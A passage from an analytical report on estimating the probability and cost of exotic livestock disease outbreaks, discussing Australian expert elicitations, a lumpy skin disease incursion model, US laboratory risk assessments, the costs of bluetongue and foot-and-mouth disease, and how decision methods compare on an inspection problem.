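Countries also need to report how much testing they did. On 1 July 2025, the Netherlands replaced free testing of sick animals with samples from 21 veterinary practices. Each practice could submit samples from up to three animals per holding and up to 14 holdings per region. This allowed at most 840 samples across 20 regions in each of the July, September and November rounds. Farmers still had to report suspected cases, so a large epidemic would very likely have been noticed, but a new serotype on a few farms might have been missed. "None detected" in 2025 is therefore weaker evidence than the same result in 2015.

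Regular antibody surveys by age group would show how many animals remained susceptible, and so whether a quiet period was likely to last. Researchers would also need long records of midge numbers from fixed sites, and measurements of how temperature affects the virus in northern midge species. Belgium has not monitored midges systematically since 2012, and the British network has about 20 traps and stops for the summer. To estimate how often the virus arrives, researchers would need the number of animals and semen batches imported from infected areas, the share tested, and better surveillance in North Africa.

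With these data, a planner could update the arrival rate and the chance of spread separately each year. The EU's change of category may make some of the data harder to get, because governments that no longer aim to eradicate a disease have less reason to pay for testing. England and colleagues expect the change to affect surveillance of the disease and the midges, and they call for long-term funding for monitoring and for sharing data between countries.

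## Whether experts and risk models can supply the probability

Planners who cannot estimate the probability from past outbreaks can ask experts for it or model how a disease might arrive. Governments have tried both. In 2021, Australian experts forecast the risk of four exotic diseases over a five-year period that has now ended. In the United States, two official assessments of the same animal-disease laboratory, published two years apart, contained estimates of yearly risk that differed about a thousandfold.

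### How the Australian experts made their estimates

Structured expert elicitation is a fixed procedure for turning several experts' judgements into numbers with stated uncertainty. The Centre of Excellence for Biosecurity Risk Analysis, a research group at the University of Melbourne, runs these exercises for the Australian government. *Be alert, not alarmed about foot and mouth disease* (Dodd, 2022), by one of the centre's researchers, describes the steps used for high-stakes decisions. Each expert first studies the question alone and makes a private estimate. The group then sees all the estimates, without names, and discusses why they differ, but does not have to agree. Each expert makes a second private estimate, and the organisers pool these into one figure. Keeping the estimates private stops a confident speaker from setting everyone's starting point in the first round and lets experts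 change their minds without saying so publicly in the second.

On 15 March 2021, the centre ran a rapid exercise of this kind with 16 participants and two hours of discussion. The participants estimated the chance that each of four diseases would enter Australia within five years, counting only incursions that the country would have to report internationally. The four included African horse sickness, a viral disease spread by midges, and lumpy skin disease, a pox of cattle and buffalo spread by biting insects. The last column below gives each estimate as a constant rate.

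| Disease | Chance within five years | Equivalent rate |
|---|---|---|
| African swine fever | 21% | 1 in 21 years |
| African horse sickness | 13% | 1 in 36 years |
| Foot-and-mouth disease | 9% | 1 in 53 years |
| Lumpy skin disease | 8% | 1 in 60 years |
| Any of the four | 42% | 1 in 9 years |

The 42% chance of at least one arrival comes from treating the four diseases as independent, which puts the chance of none at 0.79 × 0.87 × 0.91 × 0.92, or 58%. The chance of at least one would be 51% if no two diseases ever arrived in the same five years, and 21% if the others arrived only when African swine fever did. The true chance is probably somewhat below 42%, because a lapse in border checks or a surge in travel would raise several of the risks together.

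For foot-and-mouth disease, we can compare the experts' estimate with a long record. Australia's last case was in 1872, according to Animal Health Australia's *Foot-and-mouth disease (FMD)*, so by the end of 2020 the country had gone 148 full calendar years without one. If the rate has been constant, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 2% a year, or 9.6% over five years, and the experts' 9% was close to that limit. They may have had good reason to think the rate has risen. Cattle once had to reach Australia by a long sea voyage, whereas by 2022, 25,000 people a week were travelling between Australia and Bali. But border controls have improved too, and we cannot tell from the record whether the experts weighed these changes correctly.

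The centre itself advised caution because the exercise was quick, the participants were not a diverse group, and they disagreed. Their estimates for foot-and-mouth disease ranged from 1% to 19%.

### The revisions of 2022

Indonesia reported its first lumpy skin disease in March 2022 and detected foot-and-mouth disease in May. The Department of Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry's *Joint Interagency Taskforce* (2022) reports that new exercises that year raised the estimated five-year probability from 8% to 28% for lumpy skin disease and from 9% to 11.6% for foot-and-mouth disease. The estimate for at least one of the four diseases rose to 56%, which again matches the figure for independent risks if the other two estimates did not change. Agriculture minister Watt still used 21% for African swine fever in *Two billion reasons to keep Australia ASF free*.

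The new figure for lumpy skin disease corresponds to one incursion every 15 years, about four times the rate estimated a year earlier. Either the experts had not expected the virus to reach Indonesia so soon, or they had underestimated how much its arrival there would matter.

When foot-and-mouth disease reached Bali in July 2022, Dodd argued that the five-year estimate did not need to change, because the experts had already assumed that the disease would spread across Indonesia. This is nearly right, but the estimate should have stayed exactly the same only if they had been certain that the disease would reach Bali. If they had thought that 80% likely, and thought an Australian outbreak twice as likely if it happened, the news should have raised their estimate from 11.6% to 12.9%.

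The experts still disagreed widely. Their 10th-to-90th percentile range for lumpy skin disease was 4% to 56%. Converted to constant rates, this is one incursion every 122 years to one every six, a factor of 20. The range from the German outbreak record spanned a factor of 220, but the experts' narrower range may not mean less uncertainty. It mainly reflects how much they disagreed with each other, and people who read the same reports can all be wrong in the same direction.

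Because the estimates differ so widely, the result also depends on how they are pooled. The plain average of 4% and 56% is 30%, but averaging the logarithms of the odds, another common method, gives 19%. Officials were placing a "disproportionately high emphasis" on such exercises, according to an industry submission reported by Sheep Central.

### A model of lumpy skin disease

The government also commissioned a model. *Quantitative risk assessment for the introduction of lumpy skin disease virus* (Hall, Torpy and colleagues, 2022) estimated how often infected insects would bring the disease to Australia by wind, on commercial ships, on returning livestock ships, or with traditional travellers across the Torres Strait. The model assumed that the virus was already established throughout South-East Asia and Papua New Guinea, and it counted an incursion whenever a single Australian animal fell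 ill, even if the disease spread no further.

The calculation is a long chain of multiplications. It starts with the number of cattle in the country of origin and the share infected, then estimates how many insects bite them, how many of those insects pick up the virus, and how many survive the journey still carrying it. The last steps estimate how many of the surviving insects find, bite and infect a susceptible animal at the destination. Hall and colleagues repeated this for 5,532 combinations of origin, destination and type of insect.

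Nobody knows how many infectious insects must bite one animal to infect it, so the model was run for three possible numbers. The last column below gives the five-year probability at the median rate.

| Insects needed | Median estimate | 95% interval | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 5–6 years | 1 in 1,700 years to 8 a year | 59% |
| 3–5 | 1 in 286 years | 1 in 110,000 years to 1 in 4.5 years | 1.7% |
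| 30–50 | 1 in 14,652 years | 1 in 5 million years to 1 in 250 years | 0.03% |

The medians differ by a factor of more than 2,600, but the interval within each row is wider, covering a factor of at least 13,000. So even if scientists established exactly how many insects are needed, the model would not give a usable probability. Hall and colleagues had no robust data for most steps in the chain, and they warn readers not to focus on the number of incursions.

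The medians are also a poor guide to expected loss, which depends heavily on the small chance that the rate is high. In the middle row, the median rate gives a 1.7% chance of an incursion within five years. If the logarithm of the rate roughly follows a bell curve (a lognormal distribution), averaging over the possible rates gives a chance of about 10%. Much of the apparent conflict with the experts' 28% comes from comparing their average with the model's median.

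The two figures also cover different things. The experts considered every route, while the model left out the legal and illegal movement of animals, apart from infected hides carried across the Torres Strait. On the other hand, it assumed that the virus was established in all the neighbouring countries, although in 2022 it was known only in western Indonesia.

Laboratory evidence suggests that a single insect is unlikely to infect an animal. The smallest number shown to infect one was 14 mosquitoes, in unpublished work, and batches of 50 to 200 stable flies infected only 30% of the cattle they bit. But these experiments do not prove that a minimum number is needed. If 100 flies infect 30% of cattle and each fly acts independently, a single fly has about a 0.4% chance of infecting an animal, so one insect could start an outbreak, although it rarely would. Whether there is a minimum matters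 for planning because insects crossing hundreds of kilometres of sea are much more likely to arrive singly than in groups.

In *Improving our understanding of the risks of LSD incursions via non-regulated pathways*, the agriculture department concluded that the probability of an incursion was lower than previously thought, but added that the modelling was "not a forecast". In the same period, Beef Central reported that Ross Ainsworth, an Australian cattle vet based in Indonesia, considered the disease's arrival practically inevitable within five years.

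Hall and colleagues thought the model was more useful for comparing places than for estimating the overall risk. They found the greatest risk from windborne insects in the Tiwi Islands and along the coast east of Darwin, which would be sensible places to concentrate surveillance. Owada, Castonguay and colleagues describe a later model in *A geospatial model of entry pathways of lumpy skin disease virus introduction* (2026). The University of Queensland's *Model maps potential lumpy skin disease gateways to Australia* (2026) reports that this model found the northern tip of Cape York most exposed to windborne insects instead. The two results may not be directly comparable, because the earlier one also depended on how many cattle lived at the origin and destination. For insects on ships, both models put Port Hedland and Dampier among the ports at greatest risk, so that part of the ranking looks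 more reliable.

### What happened by March 2026

The five-year window closed on 15 March 2026. Australia was still free of foot-and-mouth disease in July, and Animal Health Australia's *Lumpy skin disease (LSD)* reported that lumpy skin disease had never been detected there. The July date is useful because an infection that started in the remote north-west before the window closed might not have been noticed by March. In Condon's *Exotic disease risk shadow persists over Australian beef industry* (2026), Ainsworth pointed out that some cattle there might not be seen until May or June, after the wet season. The Department of Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry's *Keeping African swine fever out of Australia*, last updated in December 2025, reported that African swine fever had never occurred in Australia.

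If African horse sickness stayed out too, none of the four diseases arrived. The experts had given that outcome a 58% chance, so it is barely evidence for or against their forecast. Suppose a rival had put the chance of any arrival at 10% instead of 42%, and a planner had thought the two forecasts equally likely to be right. After five years without an arrival, the planner should think there is a 61% chance that the rival's forecast is the right one. A rival who had forecast an 80% chance of an arrival would have lost more credibility, but there would still have been a 20% chance of no arrivals if that forecast were right.

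The revised forecast for lumpy skin disease runs until March 2027. If the disease stays out, the result will favour the model's 1.7% over the experts' 28% by only 1.4 to 1. If both forecasts stayed the same, it would take about ten five-year periods without an incursion, or 50 years, to favour the model by 20 to 1. A single incursion would favour the experts by 16 to 1, which would not prove them right but would be much more informative than another period without one.

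The virus has since come closer to Australia, reaching Bali in January 2026 after taking about three years to spread from the east end of Java. The department reviewed the risk and concluded that its existing measures were still adequate (*National Lumpy Skin Disease Action Plan Progress Report 14*, 2026). Ainsworth still has "absolutely no doubt" that the disease will reach Timor, 450 km from the Australian coast, and expects it to enter Australia eventually, but he now says there is no way to guess when.

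### Two estimates for a laboratory in Kansas

An exotic disease outbreak can also start with an escape from a laboratory, as Britain's 2007 foot-and-mouth outbreak did. The Department of Homeland Security had to assess the risk before the United States built its National Bio- and Agro-Defense Facility in Manhattan, Kansas, to study foot-and-mouth disease and other infections. Committees of the National Research Council, which gives the government scientific advice, reviewed the department's 2010 and 2012 assessments and rejected both.

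| Assessment | Event | Chance over 50 years | Yearly equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Release that causes an outbreak | About 70% | 2.4%, or 1 in 42 |
| 2012 | Accidental release | 0.11% | 0.002%, or 1 in 46,000 |

The yearly figures differ by a factor of about 1,100. The gap would be even wider if both assessments had estimated the same event, because not every release would cause an outbreak.

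The 2010 assessment described the risk as extremely low compared with that of the virus arriving from elsewhere, a risk it had not estimated. The National Research Council's *Overall Assessment, Findings, and Concluding Remarks* explains that the committee produced the 70% itself by adding up the assessment's figures over the laboratory's planned 50-year life. A yearly risk of 2.4% can sound small, but it accumulates to about 70% over that period.

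The committee did not endorse the 70% figure either, and called the assessment "not entirely adequate or valid". It thought the true risk could well be higher, because the assessors had left out some of the laboratory's routine work, made arbitrary assumptions and ignored important uncertainties.

The 2012 assessment covered 142 possible events and used more conventional methods. Improvements to the building's design may explain part of the fall in the estimate. But the second committee, in the National Research Council's *Overall Assessment, Findings, and Conclusions*, attributed much of the fall to poor assumptions.

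One of the assessors' assumptions was that all the events were independent. If two safeguards each fail once in 100 uses and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 uses. But if half of the first safeguard's failures have a cause that also disables the second, such as a badly trained team, both fail together about once in 200 uses. The assessors therefore risked greatly underestimating the probability of a joint failure.

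The assessors had also chosen optimistic values for many of the steps, while describing them as conservative. These errors compound because the values are multiplied together. If the values for five steps are each too low by a factor of four, the result is too low by a factor of 1,024, almost the whole gap between the two assessments. The committee particularly doubted the rates of human error, which did not appear to come from published research or experience. In at least one case, the assessors had assumed that the laboratory's staff would make several times fewer mistakes than similar workers elsewhere.

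However, the committee thought the assessors had overestimated the danger from earthquakes and tornadoes, partly because they had not allowed for the strength of the building. The assessors put the risk from natural hazards at about 20 times the risk from day-to-day operations. Combined with the overall figure, this implies that operations would cause a release only about once in 970,000 years. There have been too few comparable laboratories to estimate the true rate precisely, but the British escape makes a rate that low hard to believe. If 20 such laboratories had each operated for 50 years, the chance of even one release from operations would have been about 0.1% at the implied rate.

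The assessors had considered chance variation but not their own lack of knowledge, so the result looked much more precise than it was. Suppose a planner gave the 2012 figure a 99% chance of being right and the 2010 figure a 1% chance. The average yearly risk would be about 1 in 3,900, nearly 12 times the 2012 estimate, and more than 90% of it would come from the possibility that the 2012 assessment was wrong. When a model gives a very small probability, the chance that the model is wrong can affect the overall risk more than the estimate itself.

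Hall and colleagues also multiplied estimates for many uncertain steps, but they published the very wide intervals that resulted. Their model is less likely to mislead an official, even though it does not give the single probability the official wanted.

### Scoring the experts

Averaging a group's estimates treats every expert as equally reliable. The statistician Roger Cooke developed an alternative in which experts also answer questions from their field whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each question, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. The organisers score each expert on how often the truth falls where the expert said it would, and on how narrow the ranges are. Experts with better scores count for more in the pooled estimate.

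Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, examined 49 studies with 516 experts. Only 133 of the experts passed a standard statistical test of whether the true answers fell inside and outside the ranges they gave about as often as they should. But most studies included at least one or two experts who passed.

To check that the scores were not luck, the researchers set the weights using 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest. Weighting by performance beat equal weighting in 42 of the 49 studies because it produced narrower ranges. But it did slightly worse on how well the ranges matched where the true answers fell, averaging 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weighting. That is a drawback for a planner worried about a rare disaster, because a narrow range that misses the truth may be worse than a wide one that contains it.

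The middle estimates improved too. Compared with averaging the experts' own middle estimates, combining their full distributions reduced the prediction error by 29% with equal weights and by 58% with performance weights. Some experts were also better than others on these questions, by more than luck would explain. To test this, the researchers shuffled answers at random between the experts in each study. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real experts' average accuracy was higher than in at least 95% of the shuffled panels. Luck alone would have produced this in only two or three studies.

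The questions were mostly about quantities, though, not the probability of a rare event. One study covered the control of sheep scab and another the cost of invasive species in the Great Lakes, so the method applies to animal health and to estimating costs. But an expert who estimates a country's cattle imports well may not be good at judging whether a disease will arrive once in 20 years or once in 200. Scoring could still help an exercise like Australia's by identifying people who habitually give ranges that are too narrow. Dodd's account of the Australian procedure does not mention any such scoring.

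### Evidence that would settle it

Researchers can directly test whether experts can estimate these probabilities by collecting many forecasts and checking them against what happens. If experts are well calibrated, about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance should happen. Researchers would need about 180 forecasts to reliably distinguish this from a true rate of one in 20. Australia would need 225 years to produce that many by forecasting four diseases every five years. Thirty countries forecasting six diseases each could produce them in one five-year round if the outcomes were independent. Outcomes in neighbouring countries are not independent, so the countries would probably need several rounds.

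Forecasts of a disease's earlier steps towards Australia could be checked sooner than forecasts of its arrival there. In 2022, experts could have estimated when lumpy skin disease would reach Bali, and they could now do the same for Timor. A group that got several such steps right would deserve more trust in its forecast for Australia, although crossing the sea to Australia is a different problem from spreading between islands that trade livestock.

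Researchers could test parts of the model in a similar way. Hall and colleagues think individual insects carrying traces of the virus will probably reach Australia, whether or not they ever infect an animal. Once the virus is established in the islands to the north, systematic trapping on the north coast could show whether these insects arrive about as often as the model predicts. Experiments with single insects would show whether one bite can infect an animal, and how often. Hall and colleagues consider that the most important gap, but their intervals show that researchers would also need better estimates of how many insects bite cattle, pick up the virus and survive the crossing.

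Major escapes from laboratories are too rare to test a risk model, but staff mistakes happen often enough to test one. The National Research Council committee said the assessors should have looked for data on human error in similar research laboratories. Within a few years, such data could show whether an assumed error rate was right.

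## What is known about the cost of a catastrophic outbreak

The expected loss from an outbreak depends on its cost as well as its probability. The cost can be hard to establish even after an epidemic is over, when officials can add up the bills. Published totals for one epidemic can differ fivefold, and a total from one country or year can be a poor guide to another.

### One epidemic, three totals

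Three figures are in common use for the UK's foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001.

| Figure | Whose losses | Prices |
|---|---|---|
| £2.6 billion | The UK government's | Around 2001 |
| About £8 billion | Public and private | Around 2001 |
| £13.8 billion | Public (£5.2 billion) and private (£8.6 billion) | 2023–24 |

Troffaes and Gosling quote the £2.6 billion figure from a 2009 government document. They explain that controlling an outbreak means paying for culled animals and disposing of them, tracing and testing others, disinfecting farms and running the operation. The £8 billion is made up of about £3 billion in public losses and £5 billion in private losses to farms, food businesses and tourism. The £13.8 billion comes from the National Audit Office and appears to be the £8 billion adjusted for inflation, since the public and private parts are both about 1.7 times larger.

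A finance ministry worried about its own budget needs the government's costs, while a planner acting for the whole country needs the total. In the earlier break-even example, the extra vets and laboratory staff would pay for themselves at an annual outbreak probability of 1.5% using the £2.6 billion figure, but at 0.3% using the £13.8 billion figure.

Adding up everyone's losses can also overstate the damage to the country. Compensation moves money from taxpayers to farmers, so a total that includes both compensation and the value of the culled animals counts the same loss twice. Some of the visitors who avoided the countryside in 2001 presumably spent their money elsewhere in Britain.

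Other outbreaks have cost very different amounts. Public spending on BSE, the cattle brain disease, came to more than £5 billion. Compensation for avian influenza came to £58.5 million from 2020–21 to 2023–24, although that excludes the cost of the response and farmers' other losses. The National Risk Register's costs are for major outbreaks that spread undetected at first, so multiplying them by the probability of any incursion would overstate the expected cost.

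### The elicitation of 2009

After 2001, the British government and the livestock industry argued over who should pay for outbreaks and who should make the decisions that lead to them. For a consultation on a new body to manage livestock disease, government vets and economists estimated the average annual cost of several exotic diseases. *Quantifying Experts' Uncertainty About the Future Cost of Exotic Diseases* (Gosling, Hart and colleagues, 2012) describes how these experts used formal elicitation to express their uncertainty about the estimates.

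According to Troffaes and Gosling, the experts were very uncertain even about known diseases. An outbreak of an unknown disease could cost from £0.5 billion to £6 billion. The exercise concerned costs to the government, so this range presumably leaves out most private losses. In 2001, the total loss was about 2.7 times the government's loss.

A range also doesn't determine the average cost, which a planner needs to calculate expected loss. Suppose the cost follows a lognormal distribution. If the experts were 90% sure that it lay between £0.5 billion and £6 billion, the average would be £2.3 billion. If they were only 50% sure, the average would be £9.4 billion, above the top of the range, because very expensive outbreaks would be fairly likely.

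Even so, this twelvefold range is much narrower than the 220-fold range for the German outbreak rate. If a rate and a cost this uncertain had independent, roughly lognormal errors, the average annual cost would be uncertain by a factor of about 380. Knowing the exact cost would reduce that factor only to 220, while knowing the exact rate would reduce it to 12.

If farmers contribute to the cost of an outbreak only up to a ceiling, the government pays for everything above it. The Dutch Animal Health Fund has such ceilings, and *Epidemiologische en economische onderbouwing DGF-plafonds 2025/2029* (Bergevoet, Elbers and colleagues, 2023) provides the epidemiological and economic basis for the latest ones. The government would therefore bear almost all of any error in the estimated cost of the worst outbreaks, whereas it would share an error in the average cost of ordinary ones with farmers.

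### Bluetongue from one year to the next

The Dutch epidemic of bluetongue serotype 8 cost €32.4 million in its first year and €164–175 million in its second, according to a model described in *Economic impact of Bluetongue* (Rushton and Lyons, 2015). In the first year, 91% of the cost came from control measures. In the second, after officials had relaxed the controls and the virus had reached many more farms, 92% came from lost production and veterinary treatment.

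Scaling up the first year's cost would have greatly overestimated the second year's. In 2006, 185 holdings were affected, at an average cost of about €175,000 per holding. At that rate, the 6,442 holdings affected in 2007 would have cost €1.1 billion, more than six times the estimate for that year. Control measures such as export tests and movement restrictions apply to whole regions, so their cost doesn't rise in proportion to the number of sick herds.

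The number of reported holdings is a poor measure of an epidemic's size. Velthuis, Mourits and colleagues (2011) report in *Financial Evaluation of Different Vaccination Strategies for Controlling the Bluetongue Virus* that the virus had reached 94% of Dutch cattle holdings and 70% of sheep holdings by the winter of 2007–08. They used the same model to estimate what a third year would have cost without vaccination, including lost production, treatment, diagnosis and control, and assumed that every farm still free of the virus would become infected. Even so, the estimate was only about €41 million, because so few farms were left to infect. The same serotype in the same country could therefore cost €32 million, €170 million or €41 million a year, depending on immunity and on what officials did.

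Researchers also disagree about the cost of a single year. *Economic Impact of a Bluetongue Serotype 8 Epidemic in Germany* (Gethmann, Probst and Conraths, 2020) cites another Dutch estimate for 2007 of €49 million, less than a third of the model's figure. For the same year, Rushton and Lyons cite costs of US$1.4 billion for France and US$85 million for the Netherlands. The French cost was 16 times as high, although France had only about 2.4 times as many affected holdings. Rushton and Lyons attribute these costs largely to trade restrictions.

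Gethmann and colleagues estimated the cost in Germany at about €180 million for 2006 to 2018. They estimated how much less a farm earned from a sick animal than from a healthy one, multiplied this by the estimated number of sick animals, and added the value of animals that died and the cost of official measures.

| Part of the German cost | € million |
|---|---|
| Vaccination | 89 |
| Lost production, treatment and deaths | 48 |
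| Insecticide | 18 |
| Tests on animals for export | 15 |
| Monitoring and surveillance | 8 |
| Administration | 3 |

Official measures and vaccination made up 73% of the total. Rushton and Lyons similarly conclude that responding to bluetongue epidemics has cost far more than the lost production. That fits Germany and the first Dutch year, but not the second. High spending on control doesn't show that the German measures were wasteful, and Gethmann and colleagues think compulsory vaccination was worth the money because it helped to eliminate the virus quickly. To judge a vaccination campaign, a planner needs to know what the epidemic would have cost without it, which may be much more than the production losses farmers actually suffered.

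Totals in the German simulations ranged from €157 million to €203 million, but the true uncertainty is much wider. Gethmann and colleagues calculated that, using Dutch figures for the share of cattle that fell ill, German cattle losses in 2007 alone would have been between €13 million and €308 million, instead of about €30 million. They also left out the time farmers spent on sick animals, the effect of movement restrictions within Germany in the first year, and any trade lost because foreign buyers reacted to the disease.

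### The same strain in two countries

An identical virus can cause different amounts of damage, as serotype 3 did in the Netherlands and Britain. In the Netherlands in 2023, more than half of the sheep that fell ill died, and cattle had more deaths, abortions and premature births. In Britain the following winter, officials found the same strain in 126 animals, none of which showed signs of disease. England and colleagues report that the strain has since made British sheep ill in experiments, so British sheep are not resistant to it.

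They suggest that most of the infected British animals were cattle, which tend to be less severely affected, that the outbreak areas had relatively few livestock, and that the virus arrived too late in the year to infect many midges. The British figures are weak evidence about sheep, because only seven of the 126 animals were sheep. If 20% of infected sheep fell ill, the rate Gethmann and colleagues assumed for serotype 8, the chance of seeing no illness in seven would be 21%. The absence of illness in the 119 cattle is more surprising, because even if only 5% of infected cattle fell ill, the chance that none of them would is 0.2%, assuming independent cases.

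Some damage can also appear months later. British animals showed little unusual illness during 2024, but in early 2025 farmers reported abortions and calves born with neurological problems.

Planners therefore can't predict the cost of an outbreak from the serotype. *Assessment of listing and categorisation of animal diseases* (More, Bicout and colleagues, 2017), written for the European Food Safety Authority, concluded that strains of the same serotype had harmed animals to very different degrees. It proposed classifying strains by their genetics and their record of illness, deaths and spread. This would be an improvement, but planners using a record from the Netherlands would still have predicted the wrong outcome for Kent.

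### Losses since 2023

Deaths are easier to count than costs in the current epidemic. In autumn 2024, the German government said in an answer published by the Bundestag that it could not yet put a monetary value on the damage but expected considerable losses. The table values the extra deaths in three countries at the rates German compensation funds paid in 2007, which were €1,500–1,900 for cattle and €120–170 for sheep.

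| Outbreak | Extra deaths | Value at 2007 rates |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, 2023 | 55,000 sheep | €7–9 million |
| Belgium, July to December 2024 | 24,500 sheep and goats, 21,100 cattle | €35–44 million |
| Germany, July to October 2024 | 29,000 cattle | €44–55 million |

The Dutch and Belgian counts come from *Impact of BTV-3 Circulation in Belgium in 2024 and Current Knowledge Gaps* (Van Leeuw, De Leeuw and colleagues, 2025). The German count comes from *Hohe wirtschaftliche Verluste durch fehlenden Blauzungenimpfschutz zu erwarten* (2025), which cites the animal health service of Baden-Württemberg. The values are rough. Many of the dead cattle in Belgium were young calves, which are worth much less than adults, but prices have risen since 2007. The extra deaths are relative to earlier years, so bluetongue may not have caused all of them.

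Deaths are only part of the loss. Belgium recorded 6% to 13% fewer calf births in each month from September to December 2024 than in the same months of the previous three years, and milk production fell too. Some of the fall in births may be due to a shrinking national herd.

A loss that is small for a country can still be ruinous for the farms that bear it. According to a press headline cited in Dutch parliamentary questions from November 2023 (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Van Haga*, 2023), the agriculture minister considered the damage from bluetongue too small for compensation. The dead sheep were worth €7–9 million, much less than the control measures of 2006 had cost. But they made up about 4.5% of all Dutch sheep, and the deaths were concentrated in the affected flocks.

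### Australia's A$80 billion

The largest estimate in the debate is that foot-and-mouth disease could cost Australia A$80 billion. Kane explains in *Foot-and-mouth disease*, a 2022 briefing from the government's agricultural research bureau, that this is the modelled cost over ten years of a large outbreak in several states, the worst of several scenarios. In the scenarios with smaller outbreaks, Australia eradicated the disease sooner and regained its export markets much sooner, at a much lower cost.

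In every scenario, nearly all the cost came from lost exports. Australia exports about three-quarters of its livestock products. These exports were worth A$27.1 billion in 2021–22, so A$80 billion is about three years of exports. If producers tried to sell all their export beef in Australia instead, the domestic supply would rise by 270% and prices would collapse.

The estimate therefore depends mainly on how long foreign buyers stay away. Under international rules, a country that has not vaccinated can apply to regain its disease-free status three months after culling the last animal. Trading partners can take much longer to reopen their markets. After past outbreaks in other countries, the United States took between 228 and 774 days. At the 2021–22 rate, Australia would export about A$17 billion of livestock products in 228 days and A$57 billion in 774. The loss to the economy would be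 smaller than the lost sales, because farmers could keep animals back or sell some of the meat at home. The A$80 billion estimate is presumably based on a longer closure, a lasting fall in prices, or both.

An agreement with buyers to keep trading with unaffected regions would reduce the cost. Kane mentions this possibility but warns that Australia would have to negotiate it after an outbreak began, using evidence collected over time. Emergency vaccination might slow the disease, but Australia would have to destroy the vaccinated animals before it could regain full disease-free status. A policy that reduced the number of infected farms could therefore increase the total cost if it prolonged the ban.

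Planners would overstate the expected loss if they multiplied the worst-case cost of A$80 billion by the probability of any incursion. Australian experts put the chance of an incursion within five years at 11.6%, which would give an expected loss of A$9.3 billion. But the 11.6% covers every reportable incursion, including one that officials contain on a single farm. Kane gives no probability for the worst case, but if one incursion in ten led to it, those outbreaks would contribute only A$0.9 billion to the expected loss, and planners would have to add a smaller amount for the other nine.

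The figure does not apply to other countries either. The UK lost a great deal of tourism revenue in 2001, while Australia would lose mostly export revenue. A country that eats most of its own meat would lose less from a trade ban than Australia, even if the disease infected the same number of farms.

### Heavy-tailed losses

A few extreme outbreaks could account for most of the expected loss. The economist Martin Weitzman made the best-known argument of this kind in 2009, about climate change. Anyone estimating the variability of losses from limited data should give extreme losses a higher probability than a bell curve would. Each pound lost also does more harm when the total loss is large, because people are left poorer. If the probability of a loss falls more slowly than its harm grows, the expected harm has no finite value, and the result of a cost-benefit analysis depends on the upper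 limit the analyst sets.

A simple model shows when this happens. Suppose every major outbreak costs at least £0.5 billion, and the chance that it costs more than £x billion is:

Pr(cost > x) = (0.5 / x)^α

The smaller α is, the heavier the tail. If α is 1, one major outbreak in ten costs more than £5 billion and one in 100 more than £50 billion. If losses cannot exceed a limit M, the average cost is the area under this probability curve from zero to M, counting the probability as 1 below £0.5 billion. The table gives the average in billions of pounds.

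| Upper limit on the cost | α = 2 | α = 1 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £14 billion | 1.0 | 2.2 | 4.8 |
| £50 billion | 1.0 | 2.8 | 9.5 |
| £500 billion | 1.0 | 4.0 | 31 |
| None | 1.0 | Infinite | Infinite |

The limit hardly matters when α is 2, but when α is 0.5, raising it from £50 billion to £500 billion more than triples the average, so the result would depend heavily on the limit a planner chose. There have been too few outbreaks to tell which case applies. When the standard method is used to estimate α from four major outbreaks, the standard error is about half the estimate.

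Livestock losses are bounded because an epidemic cannot kill more animals than a country has or stop more exports than the country sells. The expected loss therefore cannot be infinite. The £13.8 billion lost in 2001 is about half of 1% of the UK's current annual output, so even an outbreak that cost several times as much would not make the country as a whole much poorer. This removes most of the reason for giving each extra pound of national loss more weight. These arguments are convincing for foot-and-mouth disease and bluetongue.

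The case for an upper limit on cost is weaker for a disease that can infect people, because the value of a country's livestock does not limit the cost of human illness. Troffaes and Gosling list public health among the influences on the cost of an outbreak. The unknown disease in the 2009 elicitation could be one that infects people. A planner might do better to include that possibility in preparations for human epidemics than in the estimated cost of an animal disease.

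Past costs are misleading even when the tail is bounded. With α at 1 and a maximum cost of £50 billion, the average outbreak costs £2.8 billion, but 82% of outbreaks cost less than that. A planner with records of five outbreaks would have a 37% chance of having seen only below-average costs, and would then underestimate the average however carefully those costs had been measured.

### The outbreak cost in the inspection problem

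The worked example assumed that a missed infection costs 10 million. With that cost and an infection probability r of 0.00148, ten tests were the best choice. The next table varies the cost and keeps r the same.

| Cost of an outbreak | Best number of tests | Expected loss with that number | Extra loss from running ten tests instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 5 | 1.52 million | 22,000 |
| 10 million | 10 | 3.00 million | 0 |
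| 20 million | 18 | 5.86 million | 65,000 |
| 100 million | 72 | 24.4 million | 4.8 million |

The best number of tests rises almost in proportion to the cost of an outbreak, because each test costs 2,000 more than the one before, while the losses it prevents are proportional to the outbreak's cost. Ten tests are best only if an outbreak costs between about 9.9 million and 11.1 million. If the cost were as uncertain as that of an unknown disease, ranging twelvefold from 2.9 million to 34.6 million, the best number could be anywhere from 3 to 29.

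Moderate errors in the cost estimate, however, raise the expected loss only slightly, as moderate errors in the prior did. A planner who ran ten tests when the true cost was 5 million or 20 million would raise the expected loss by less than 2%. But with a tenfold error, where the true cost was 100 million, ten tests would raise it by about 20%.

Planners can greatly underestimate the average cost of an outbreak if their records include no rare, extreme ones. If 99 outbreaks in 100 cost 10 million and the other cost 1 billion, the average would be 19.9 million and the planner should run 18 tests. But a record of 50 outbreaks would have a 61% chance of including none of the expensive ones, and the planner would then run only 10 tests.

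## Whether the methods recommend different actions

Planners can compare the methods directly on the inspection problem by applying each one to the same loss formula. The table again uses an outbreak cost of 10 million and allows r, the probability that any one animal is infected, to take any value from 0 to 0.00148.

| Method | What the planner supplies | Number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Info-gap | Critical cost of 3 million | 10 |
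| Γ-minimax | Range for r | 10 |
| Bayesian | Prior with a mean of 0.0016 | 10 |
| Minimax regret | Range for r | 5 |
| Maximality | Range for r | Any from 1 to 10 |

The info-gap and Γ-minimax planners both run ten tests because a critical cost of 3 million and an upper limit of 0.00148 on r lead them to judge each policy at the same r. If the critical cost were 1 million, the info-gap planner would run only four tests, while a Γ-minimax planner with the same range for r would still run ten.

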